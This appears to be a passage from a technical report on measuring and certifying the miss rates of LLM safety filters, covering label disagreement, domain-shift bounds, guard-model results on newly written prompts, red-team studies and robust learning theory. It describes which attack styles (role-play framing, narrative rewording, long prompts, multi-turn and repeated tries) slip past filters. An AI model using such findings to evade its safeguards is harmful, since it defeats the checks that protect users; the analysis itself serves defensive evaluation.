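Other datasets have similar problems. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected three annotations for each of 1,725 test items. Agreement on whether the prompt was harmful had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) had people relabel prompts from the wider WildGuard collection that were borderline for a group of classifiers. The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of them. This rate applies only to borderline prompts, but a test of a strong filter depends heavily on them.

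A high rate of agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 1,050 model responses and agreed on 92.57% of them. One marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103, which implies an overlap of only 93. If the first person's labels were the standard, the second person would have missed 42% of the harmful responses. Automated safety judges also disagree, with a kappa of 0.56 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

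As filters improve, wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had incorrect labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its own filter's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 74 cases that had been labelled successful jailbreaks but that an automated evaluator had not counted as such. Without seeing either judgment, they decided that 16 were not successful jailbreaks.

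A second review of this kind is useful, but reviewing only the apparent misses favours the filter, because it corrects only the labelling errors that count against the filter. Settling all the labels before running the filter is fairer. Dropping prompts on which labellers disagree also lowers the error rate, but the certificate then covers only clear-cut prompts. A 0.1% limit requires fewer than one wrong label per 1,000 harmful prompts, and none of these agreement figures suggests labels that accurate.

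### Checking a claimed miss rate

Five questions help in judging a published figure.

1. How many harmful prompts did the test contain, and how many did the filter miss? A filter that catches all of 135 harmful prompts has a certified miss rate of 2.2%, not zero.
2. Where did the prompts come from? Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The small sample gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap.
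3. Who labelled them? The report should give the number of labellers, how often they agreed on harmful prompts in particular, and what happened to the prompts on which they disagreed.
4. Had the filter's developers, or the developers of the model underneath it, already used the prompts? Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in Aegis 2.0 repeated a prompt from the training set. For 34 of those rows, the two sets gave different labels.
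5. How many versions did the team test on these prompts, and what did it learn between tests? Versions fixed in advance need only the union-bound correction, but if developers read the misses and then changed the filter, the claim needs a new sample.

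## Measuring filters on phrasings they were not trained on

A filter that catches all of 299 held-out harmful prompts has a certified miss rate below 1%, but only for prompts from the same distribution. If one in 200 harmful prompts in that distribution uses a role-play framing, and the filter misses all of these and no others, its miss rate is 0.5%. If every attacker adopts the framing, the miss rate rises to 100%.

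### A limit on the error after a change in prompts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how far the error can rise. Call the distribution that supplied the training prompts the old one, and the distribution of future prompts the new one. Every filter in the hypothesis class H satisfies

new error ≤ old error + Δ + λ

Two filters in H may disagree on a different share of the new prompts than of the old ones. The divergence Δ is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of filters in H. The joint error λ is the smallest total that any single filter in H can achieve when its error on old prompts is added to its error on new prompts.

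The proof is short. Let h be the team's filter and g the filter that achieves λ.

1. On new prompts, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on new prompts.
2. By the definition of Δ, that rate is at most Δ plus the rate at which they disagree on old prompts.
3. On old prompts, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their old errors combined.
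4. Adding these up gives the old error of h, plus Δ, plus both errors of g, which sum to λ.

Suppose two keyword filters in H have the same word list, except that one also includes "grandmother". If 1% of old prompts and 40% of new prompts contain that word and no other listed word, the filters disagree on exactly those prompts, so Δ is at least 39 percentage points. The old labels give very little evidence about which filter is better, but the choice determines whether the filter flags 40% of new prompts.

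Suppose attackers phrase their requests using exactly the same listed words as prompts from crime writers. Any keyword list must then block both or pass both. If the writers send 5% of old prompts and the attackers send 10% of new ones, blocking both wrongly stops 5% of old prompts and passing both misses 10% of new ones, so λ is at least 5%. When only harmful prompts count, as for a miss rate, λ is zero for any class that includes the filter that blocks everything, and only the Δ term accounts for the change from old prompts to new ones.

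More labelled prompts from the old distribution can reduce only the old error. Δ depends on the class and the two distributions, and λ also depends on the correct labels, so neither changes as the training set grows. With an old error of 1%, a Δ of 30% and a λ of 5%, the limit is 36%. If ten times as many old labels cut the old error to 0.1%, the limit falls to 35.1%.

Changing the class of filters can help, but lowering Δ may raise λ. A smaller class has fewer pairs of filters, so Δ falls or stays the same, while λ rises or stays the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a similar trade-off between old error, divergence and the ability to adapt. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that there is no hope of successful adaptation if λ is large.

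A team can estimate Δ without labels, because checking whether two filters disagree only requires running them. Ben-David and colleagues relate this kind of estimate to training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. But for a linear probe on 4,096 activations, their guarantee requires about 1.1 billion unlabelled prompts from each distribution to reduce the allowance for sampling error to 5 percentage points.

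For linear probes, Δ may also reach its maximum of 100%. This happens if some probe separates all the new prompts from all the old ones, because that probe and the one that passes everything then disagree on every new prompt and on no old prompt. The bound is then vacuous, even though the team's filter may classify every new prompt correctly. The bound is more useful for explaining why filters fail on new phrasings than for certifying that they won't.

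A better training method cannot remove the need for such conditions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this for learners that have labelled old prompts and unlabelled new ones. If the old and new distributions are not similar, or if no single filter works well on both, the other assumptions do not guarantee success, even when every prompt keeps the same correct label. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the old prompts that most resemble the new ones, but this is unreliable too. They constructed pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly worsens it in the other.

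Unlabelled prompts from the new distribution can still help. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of prompts needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some settings, most of those prompts can be unlabelled and come from the new distribution, and the number of labelled prompts needed from the old distribution depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

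Labelled new prompts help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors on new prompts and 1 − α to errors on old ones. This weighted error differs from the error on new prompts by at most (1 − α)(Δ + λ), which shrinks as α rises. Putting all the weight on a few new labels would make the estimate noisy, so the best α depends on the sizes of both samples and on the divergence.

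### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

Young tested ten guard models with public weights on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets. The other 145 were new, and many were disguised as business enquiries, academic research or pleas to customer service. The comparison covers nine of the models.

| Filter | New prompts correct | Public prompts correct | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
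| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 51.0% | 60.9% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.7% | 56.2% | 6.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 46.9% | 84.8% | 37.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 41.5% | 87.1% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 33.8% | 91.0% | 57.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 29.7% | 57.5% | 27.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 27.6% | 66.2% | 38.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 24.8% | 51.1% | 26.2 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 24.1% | 64.8% | 40.6 |

These accuracies count both misses and false alarms, but about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. Young's totals allow a fairer comparison. Across both sets, Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 767 of 935 harmful prompts and 465 of 510 harmless ones. It was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts. Depending on how many of the ten new harmless prompts it passed, it missed 9% to 10% of the public harmful prompts and 64% to 71% of the new harmful ones. The different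 shares of harmless prompts therefore do not explain the drop in accuracy.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it did badly on the public prompts and so had little room to get worse. By the same arithmetic, it caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and failed on about a third of the harmless ones. Young argues that the ability to generalise should be the main measure of a guard model, and suggests this model may be a better choice where novel attacks are likely. However, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B was right on only four fewer of the new prompts and was far more accurate on the public ones.

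The new-prompt figures may be poor estimates of miss rates for future attacks. The sample is small, and Young acknowledges that it may be biased towards attack styles expected to succeed. Some prompts are questionable tests of a harmful-content filter. One asks a shop for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family, and there is no obvious reason for a guard model designed to detect weapons advice and hate speech to block it. The labellers agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but their policy may still have differed from the one each model had learned.

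The public scores may be too high. If developers trained on those datasets, the 91.0% is partly training accuracy, and the drop overstates the effect of new phrasing. Young notes that the results cannot separate contamination from a change in distribution.

Some outputs were also hard to parse because the models answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 12.5% for the Granite model, but its results table implies about 50%, perhaps because only one figure counts unreadable outputs as errors. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. These problems probably do not explain the 57-point drop, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

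### Test sets chosen to differ from the training set

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They drew every test set from a different distribution than the training and validation data, and some types of attack appeared only in the test sets.

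The table gives miss rates for a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a filter.

| Harmful test prompts | Type present in training | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
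| Attacks with known jailbreak techniques applied | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically reworded attacks | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe misses 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of reworded ones. The appendix lists 918, 320 and 431 attacks of these types, though the published rates fit smaller sets of 862 short and 259 multi-turn attacks. With either set of counts, the differences between the miss rates are too large for sampling error to explain.

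New phrasing did not always make attacks harder to detect. The selected probe missed fewer attacks after the researchers applied publicly known jailbreak techniques to them, even though its training set contained no such examples. This may be because these techniques leave obvious traces. The reworded attacks, by contrast, had no standard form. A language model turned each request into a narrative, and a second check confirmed that the response was still harmful, so the rewording had not made the request innocent.

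The very long prompts show how much the choice of class matters. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute a short attack. The selected probe instead calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. This reduced the miss rate on long prompts from 99.1% to 3.0% without any long training examples. It helped much less with the reworded attacks, which may not contain a window of harmful-looking tokens.

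Adding the missing type of example to the training data also helped, but mainly on that type. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones. Adding long examples to the training data cut that miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The probe's miss rate on reworded attacks fell only from 43.4% to 35.5%.

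Some other probes missed far fewer reworded attacks because they blocked much more. One missed only 3.9% but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe's error rates also depend on its threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses. An earlier version of their analysis gave misses a fifth of this weight. With that setting, the selected design missed 69.6% of reworded attacks instead of 42.5%, but raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%.

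Choosing the best of 100 random seeds on the validation data lowered the weighted test error, compared with the median seed, by a mean of 0.8 percentage points across designs and a median of 0.3. Switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 3.9 points. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test data than the median seed. Often a much better seed was available, but choosing by validation results missed it. A union-bound correction for 100 versions would guard against choosing a seed that did well on the validation data by chance, but it would not make the validation prompts resemble the test prompts.

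### Attackers excluded from training

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the AI company Anthropic, tests filters on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The training data contained no exchanges from these red-teamers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best linear probe when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

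This probe stopped improving at about a quarter of the available training data. The bound would predict this if the probe's error on the training distribution were already low and the remaining failures came from differences between the training data and the red-teamers' attacks. But a linear probe may also be unable to represent a better boundary, or the synthetic training data may contain labelling mistakes that extra examples repeat. Testing the probe on fresh prompts from the training distribution would help distinguish these cases. An error close to zero would make the change in distribution the likelier cause, while an error that had also stopped falling above zero would point to the probe's linear form or the labels.

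Changes to the probe itself did reduce the success rate of attacks. Reading every layer of the model instead of only some helped, as did a training method that averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gives more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most suspicious.

The 1.4% figure is better evidence about unfamiliar attackers than a figure from a random split would have been. However, the researchers compared several designs on these same exchanges, so the best result may be slightly better than that design would achieve on new ones. The excluded red-teamers attacked in the same narrow domain, weapons of mass destruction, and may have used tactics similar to those in the training data. Exchanges from the same person are also not independent, so the effective sample size may be much smaller than 7,000.

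The production system combines a probe with a fine-tuned language model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against it and found one high-risk vulnerability. It would be a mistake, for four reasons, to treat these attempts as independent draws with a single failure and use the binomial calculation to infer a 95% upper limit of about one failure in 42,000 attempts.

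- The count is not a miss rate. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. An attempt is a single query. A query that extracts one harmful answer is a failure of the filter but does not count as a high-risk vulnerability.
- Attempts depend on one another. A red-teamer learns from each refusal, and thousands of queries may explore variations of one idea.
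- Future attackers are not a random sample of people in a bounty programme. For an earlier two-stage version, the programme found no strategy that answered every question in detail comparable to an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.
- Discovery changes the rate. Once one person finds a working strategy, others can use it repeatedly.

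The result is weak even as a comparison between systems. The oldest system in the paper had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if vulnerabilities occurred independently. The newer system may well be more robust, but we cannot tell by how much from a single discovery.

### Miss rates for different families of attack

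Later tests in 2026 confirm that a filter's miss rate can differ greatly between families of attack. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard let through 3% of the attacks in one family and 21% in another. Llama Guard and two other guards each let through at least 98.5% of the sessions in a multi-turn family. Attacks that got past the filter did not always cause harm, because the protected model itself refused many requests. In the multi-turn family, attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time with no guard and 16.2% with Llama Guard.

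*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two automated methods of searching for attacks. Against one guard, the first method succeeded on 3% of attempts and the second on about 19%, even though the second tried a median of only 24 candidates per harmful behaviour and the first tried 720. A team using only the first method would have concluded that this guard was the most worth keeping.

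A more extreme case is *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which classifies prompts from numerical summaries of their meaning. At its default threshold, it caught all 60 attacks in one unfamiliar family, all 100 in another and none of 60 in a third. The second family consisted of encoded text, and the filter caught only 7% of those attacks without a step that decoded the prompts first. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught every attack in the third family, but a lower threshold can also add false alarms, and the team would need to know about the attack before choosing that threshold.

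Some defences generalise well across attack families. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts a language model's attention heads so that the model rejects harmful requests. The model rejected 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful prompts, and 96.6% after training on three families. With either training set, it also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in a test for excessive refusals. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers the related task of detecting attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. It left one of four attack families out of training at a time, and the detector caught 99.98% of attacks in the omitted families with no false alarms.

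These results are compatible with the failures. Attacks that seek hidden instructions all share a goal, so a detector that recognises the goal need not recognise each phrasing. In the bound, an unfamiliar family matters only if it changes how often filters in the class disagree, or if no filter in the class can handle both old and new prompts. The families in such tests also existed before the defence did, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who designs phrasings to defeat it.

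### Repeated tries

A miss rate describes one prompt, but an attacker can send many. If each try gets past the filter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of T tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^T

An attacker who makes 100 independent tries against a filter with a 1% miss rate has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of getting at least one prompt through. With 299 tries, the chance is 95%. The zero-failure rule also gives 299, because both calculations find the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 5%. A team therefore needs about as many harmful prompts to certify a 1% miss rate as an attacker needs to get past a filter with that miss rate.

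An attacker's chance of getting past the filter at least once in 100 independent tries stays below 5% only if the filter's miss rate is below about 0.051%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence requires testing the filter on 5,841 harmful prompts without a miss.

Assuming that tries are independent can be wrong in either direction. Resending an identical prompt to a deterministic filter produces the same decision, and different wordings of one request may also succeed or fail together. Suppose that half of all harmful requests have a 2% chance of getting through on each try and the rest never get through. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of success within 100 tries, averaged over requests, is 43% instead of the 63% that independence would give. If the filter misses every wording of 1% of requests and no wording of the rest, the chance stays at 1% however many times the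 attacker tries.

Kramár and colleagues tested whether an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. They gave an attacking language model up to ten turns, with feedback after each, and ran 20 copies of the attack on each of 100 harmful requests. For each request, they used the share of copies that succeeded on the first turn to calculate how often independent repetitions of that turn would succeed. On average, independent repetition did better than learning from feedback at every number of turns above one. When the attacker also saw successful and failed attacks from other runs, it gained a negligible advantage over repetition.

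That experiment used one kind of automated attacker, so people or stronger models might learn better than it did. Kramár and colleagues also used an automatic search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate on a single turn from 20% to 26%. The formula treats p as fixed, but a better attacker raises it.

When an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways, the relevant measure is the filter's robust error on harmful prompts, which is the share of requests for which at least one available phrasing gets past the filter. Filters with the same average miss rate can have different robust errors.

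## Guaranteeing correct decisions on a declared set of rephrasings

A rephrasing map U gives, for each prompt x, the set U(x) of texts an attacker may send in place of x. The usual term in the research papers is "perturbation map", because many of them deal with small changes to images. Take the prompt "How do I bake bread without an oven?" If U allows each letter to be capital or small, U(x) contains 2^28 texts, about 268 million, because the prompt has 28 letters. A different U might allow synonyms, translation into ten languages, or an opening such as "You are a ship's cook."

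A filter makes a robust error on a prompt if it is wrong on at least one text in U(x). If it passes 999 versions of the bread question and blocks one, the whole prompt counts as an error. The filter's robust error is the share of prompts, harmful or harmless, that count as errors.

Ordinary training looks for a filter that makes few errors on the labelled prompts. Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust training) looks for the filter in H that makes the fewest robust errors on them, so the goal is to fit every rephrasing of every training prompt. Each rephrasing gets the same label as its original, so people still label only n prompts. Developers approximate robust training with adversarial training, which searches for rephrasings that currently fool the filter and trains on those.

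### Counting patterns of robust errors

The growth-function bound counts labelings of 2n prompts, because a labeling determines which prompts the filter gets wrong. A filter makes a robust error on a prompt if it is wrong on at least one of the prompt's rephrasings. Labelings of the original prompts don't determine the robust errors, because two filters can agree on all the original prompts and differ on their rephrasings. The bound must therefore count the possible patterns of robust errors across the 2n prompts. The rest of the double-sample argument carries over, since it depends only on whether the filter makes an error on each prompt.

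If H is finite, the number of prompts needed doesn't change. Each filter has one pattern, so there are at most |H| patterns for any U, even if U(x) is infinite. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a 500-token policy for a frozen model still needs 588,289 prompts, and a probe with 4,097 numbers of 16 bits each still needs 4.54 million. However, the filter must now make no robust errors on those prompts, which is much harder.

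For a probe with real-valued weights, suppose that U(x) never contains more than k texts. The 2n prompts then have at most 2nk rephrasings between them, and the labeling of those texts determines every robust error. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labelings to (2enk/d)^d, so the sample size becomes

n ≥ 200 × (d·log₂(2enk/d) + 5.3)

The number of rephrasings appears only inside the logarithm. For the probe on 4,096 activations, d is 4,097 and the results are as follows.

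| Rephrasings per prompt | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 million |
| 1,000 | 20.2 million |
| 1 million | 28.8 million |
| 3.5 billion | 38.8 million |

The last row corresponds to a 20-word prompt in which every word has two synonyms, since 3^20 is about 3.5 billion. In the agnostic setting with ε = 5%, allowing 1,000 rephrasings raises the number of prompts needed from 161 million to 258 million.

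In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) analysed this limited adversary by treating the learner and attacker as opponents in a zero-sum game. Their bound for robust training grows like d·log(k)/ε, apart from further logarithmic factors. An earlier version had a factor of k·log k, which is 1,000 times larger than log k when k = 1,000.

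Covering 1,000 rephrasings of each prompt less than doubles the labelling required, but it increases computation far more. Checking one candidate probe against 20.2 million prompts with 1,000 rephrasings each means classifying 20.2 billion texts.

Certifying a finished filter takes far fewer labels. Each prompt either produces a robust error or doesn't, so the zero-failure rule applies unchanged. If a filter catches every declared rephrasing of each of 299 held-out harmful prompts, its robust error on harmful prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 rephrasings per prompt, the test takes 299 labels and 299,000 runs of the filter.

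### Unlimited rephrasings and the adversarial VC dimension

When U(x) can be infinite, the bound with k no longer limits the number of patterns. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) provides another way to limit it by defining the adversarial VC dimension, the size of the largest set of labelled prompts on which the class can produce every pattern of robust errors. If this dimension is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma applies directly to the patterns, with this dimension in place of d.

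For linear classifiers, Cullina and colleagues proved that the two dimensions are equal if the attacker can move the activation vector by at most a fixed distance r in any direction. The probe on 4,096 activations would therefore still need 11.4 million prompts, even though the attacker has infinitely many options. Robust training in this case amounts to requiring a margin, because a probe that classifies a training prompt correctly, with its boundary more than r away, is also right on every vector within distance r of that prompt.

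*Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Qi and Wilder, 2019) argues that networks whose units output only +1 or −1 also keep a bound of the same order. The proof has a gap because it considers the attacker's effect on each first-layer unit separately. One change to the input affects all these units at once, and the separate effects do not determine which combinations the attacker can produce.

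The adversarial VC dimension can also be far larger than d. Suppose each filter in a class blocks exactly one text. No filter blocks two texts, so d = 1. Suppose also that there are ten harmless prompts, and that for every group of them some text is a possible rephrasing of each prompt in the group and of none of the others. The filter that blocks this text makes robust errors on exactly that group, so the class produces all 1,024 patterns of robust errors on the ten prompts. Cullina and colleagues construct overlaps of this kind with points on a grid, for any number of prompts.

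Linear classifiers have the same problem if the sets of rephrasings have irregular shapes. If the 1,024 texts lie on a circle in a space of two features, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A linear classifier can therefore block any single text, so linear classifiers on two features also produce all 1,024 patterns. The result for fixed distances holds because every prompt's set has the same convex shape. We have no reason to expect this of sets made up of translations, euphemisms and role-play, as represented in a language model's activations.

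### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that robust training can fail completely. In their example, every learner that must output a member of H (a "proper" learner) fails. This is stronger evidence than a large adversarial VC dimension, which shows only that one proof fails, so robust training might still work for some other reason.

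This example uses 3,000 harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, whose sets of rephrasings do not overlap. H contains one filter for every choice of 1,000 of these prompts. Each filter blocks exactly one rephrasing of each of its chosen prompts and passes every other text, including all the original prompts. Each prompt has enough rephrasings that no two filters need to block the same text.

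This class has d = 1. To shatter two texts, it would need one filter that blocks both and another that blocks only the first. Both filters would then block the first text, but at most one filter in the class blocks any given text.

Suppose that traffic consists of 2,000 of the 3,000 prompts in equal shares, and the learner does not know which. One filter in H blocks rephrasings of only the other 1,000 prompts, so its robust error is zero. The learner labels 1,000 prompts from traffic. It can avoid every filter that fails on a prompt it has seen, but it still has to return a filter that fails on 1,000 unseen prompts. At least half of the unseen prompts are in traffic, so at least 500 of these failures, averaged over the possible choices of traffic, are on the 2,000 prompts that users send. The average robust error is therefore at least 25%.

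More labels would help with this particular class. It has about 10^827 filters, so the finite-class bound gives a guarantee at about 191,000 prompts. But the construction works with any number m in place of 1,000, and Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for every m into one class that still has d = 1. No proper learner can learn this combined class robustly, however many prompts it is given.

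A learner can avoid this problem if it is allowed to return a filter outside H. Such a learner is called improper. In the example with 3,000 prompts, it can classify each text by a majority vote of any three different filters in H. At most one of the three blocks any given text, so the vote passes every text and makes no robust errors, though the vote itself is not in H.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every U. However, their bound on the number of prompts was of order d·d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension and can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. At d = 20, that could multiply the number of prompts by about 2 million. Their learner also built its filters one after another and needed on the order of n^d robust training runs.

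### Voting over robustly trained filters

Two papers removed the extra factor in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published a proof in August for the realizable setting, in which some filter in H has a robust error of zero. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave a different proof that they had found independently. Both show that a number of prompts of order

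(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

is enough for every U. No guarantee for all distributions can do better than this by more than a constant factor. If U(x) contains only x itself, robust learning is ordinary learning, and ordinary learning already needs that order of prompts.

Both learners use bagging, the voting method that Larsen proved optimal for ordinary learning. Montasser repeatedly picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t prompts with replacement from the first t, and robustly trains a filter on them. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep each training prompt independently with probability 1/2.

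A vote can succeed where its members fail because the attacker has to fool at least half of them with the same text. Each robustly trained filter may misclassify some text in U(x), as every filter in the recipe example does for some prompts, but different filters may fail on different texts. Montasser makes this precise by fixing one rephrasing for each prompt in advance. A robustly trained filter is right on the fixed rephrasing of every training prompt, so ordinary learning theory, with the ordinary d, limits how often it fails on the fixed rephrasings of new prompts. This limit holds however the rephrasings are chosen, even if each is the one that fools the largest share of filters. So for most prompts, even the most effective rephrasing fools only a small share of the filters.

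In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri need on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² prompts to reach a robust error within ε of the best in the class, which is again optimal up to a constant. Their method keeps the share of filters that vote to block and uses separate labelled prompts to choose the cutoff for that share. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger by a factor of about (log n)².

### The counting proof

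Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable setting is short and relies mainly on the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Start with n labelled prompts that some filter in H fits robustly, and robustly train one filter on each of the 2^n subsets of these prompts. Then test each prompt by checking whether a majority vote of the 2^(n−1) filters trained without it is right on all its rephrasings. Let q be the number of prompts that fail this test. For each of them, fix one rephrasing on which the vote is wrong, and call it the prompt's witness.

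1. For each failed prompt, at least half of the filters that omit it are wrong on its witness. That is at least a quarter of all 2^n filters. Averaged over all the filters, then, a filter is wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses.
2. No filter is wrong on more than q witnesses. If fewer than a sixteenth of the filters were wrong on at least q/5 of them, the average would fall below q/4. So at least 2^n/16 filters are wrong on at least q/5 witnesses each.
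3. Record for each filter which witnesses it gets wrong. The witnesses are q fixed texts, so the number of different records, M, is at most the number of labelings that H can produce on q texts. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, M ≤ (eq/d)^d when q ≥ d. At least one record with q/5 or more errors must therefore belong to at least 2^n/(16M) filters.
4. Robust training fits every rephrasing of every prompt in the subset. If a filter is wrong on a witness, its subset must have omitted that prompt. All the filters that share the record from step 3 therefore come from subsets that omit the same q/5 or more prompts. There are at most 2^(n−q/5) such subsets.
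5. Comparing steps 3 and 4 gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. The inequality fails once q reaches 60d, so q is at most 60d.

Step 3 removes the dependence on the size of U. The attacker may choose from infinitely many rephrasings, but the proof uses only one witness for each failed prompt, and the class can label those q texts in only a limited number of ways.

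Leaving out one of n independent prompts and testing on it is equivalent to training on n − 1 prompts and testing on a new one. The expected robust error of the vote is therefore at most 60d/n. For the probe with d = 4,097, 60d is 245,820, so this bound guarantees an expected robust error of at most 1% with about 24.6 million labelled prompts.

The constant 60 has to work for every d, including d = 1. With d = 4,097, the inequality in step 5 already fails at about 32.3d, which lowers the requirement to about 13.2 million.

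These figures limit the average error over training samples, whereas the earlier bounds hold with 95% confidence. To get high confidence, Hanneke and Shaeiri construct a vote from the first t prompts for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority of those votes. If the final majority is wrong on some text, at least half of the votes are wrong on it, so this step at most doubles the error. They do not state the other constant, but the corresponding step in Montasser's proof has a factor of 4.82. With both factors, the probe would need about 127 million prompts.

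This is more than the 20.2 million that a single robustly trained probe needs for 1,000 rephrasings. The growth-function bound with k reaches 127 million only when a prompt has about 2^138 rephrasings, for example when each of 138 words has one synonym. If the probe has 16-bit weights, 4.54 million prompts are enough for every U without a vote. The new theorems are therefore less useful than the cruder counts for setting a probe's labelling budget. They do establish how the number of prompts must grow, and they apply when neither the filters nor the rephrasings can be usefully counted.

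### The number of training runs

Training 2^n filters is infeasible, so a team has to train filters on a random sample of the subsets and hope that their vote agrees with the vote of all 2^n filters on every text the attacker might choose. The number of filters needed depends on the dual VC dimension, d*.

The dual VC dimension, d*, exchanges the roles of filters and texts. Texts shatter a set of filters if, for every way of assigning "block" or "pass" to the filters, some text receives exactly those decisions. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of filters that texts can shatter. A random sample of order d* filters represents the full vote on all texts at once, for the same reason that a random sample of prompts represents traffic for all filters at once.

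Montasser notes that d* equals d for linear classifiers, which suggests a vote of several thousand probes, up to an unstated constant. Four thousand probes on 4,096 activations have about 16 million weights, roughly as many as one weight matrix in an 8-billion-weight model, so running them all takes little compute. A team can train the probes in parallel because the training runs are independent. A vote over thousands of fine-tuned language models would take far too much compute.

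Montasser also proved that no method avoids the dependence on d* in general. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner needs at least d* calls to a robust training procedure. With fewer calls, its robust error on some distribution exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, however many labelled prompts it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three independently trained filters is enough.

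The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. In this class, at most one filter disagrees with the rest on each text. Suppose the learner trains only two filters, and there are two texts, one that every filter blocks except the first and another that every filter passes except the second. The first filter passes both texts and the second blocks both, so neither distinguishes them. The correct filter is a third one, which blocks one text and passes the other. In Montasser's construction, the learner cannot tell from the training prompts which text is which either, so it can only guess. Training three different filters avoids this problem, because at least two of them are right on every text.

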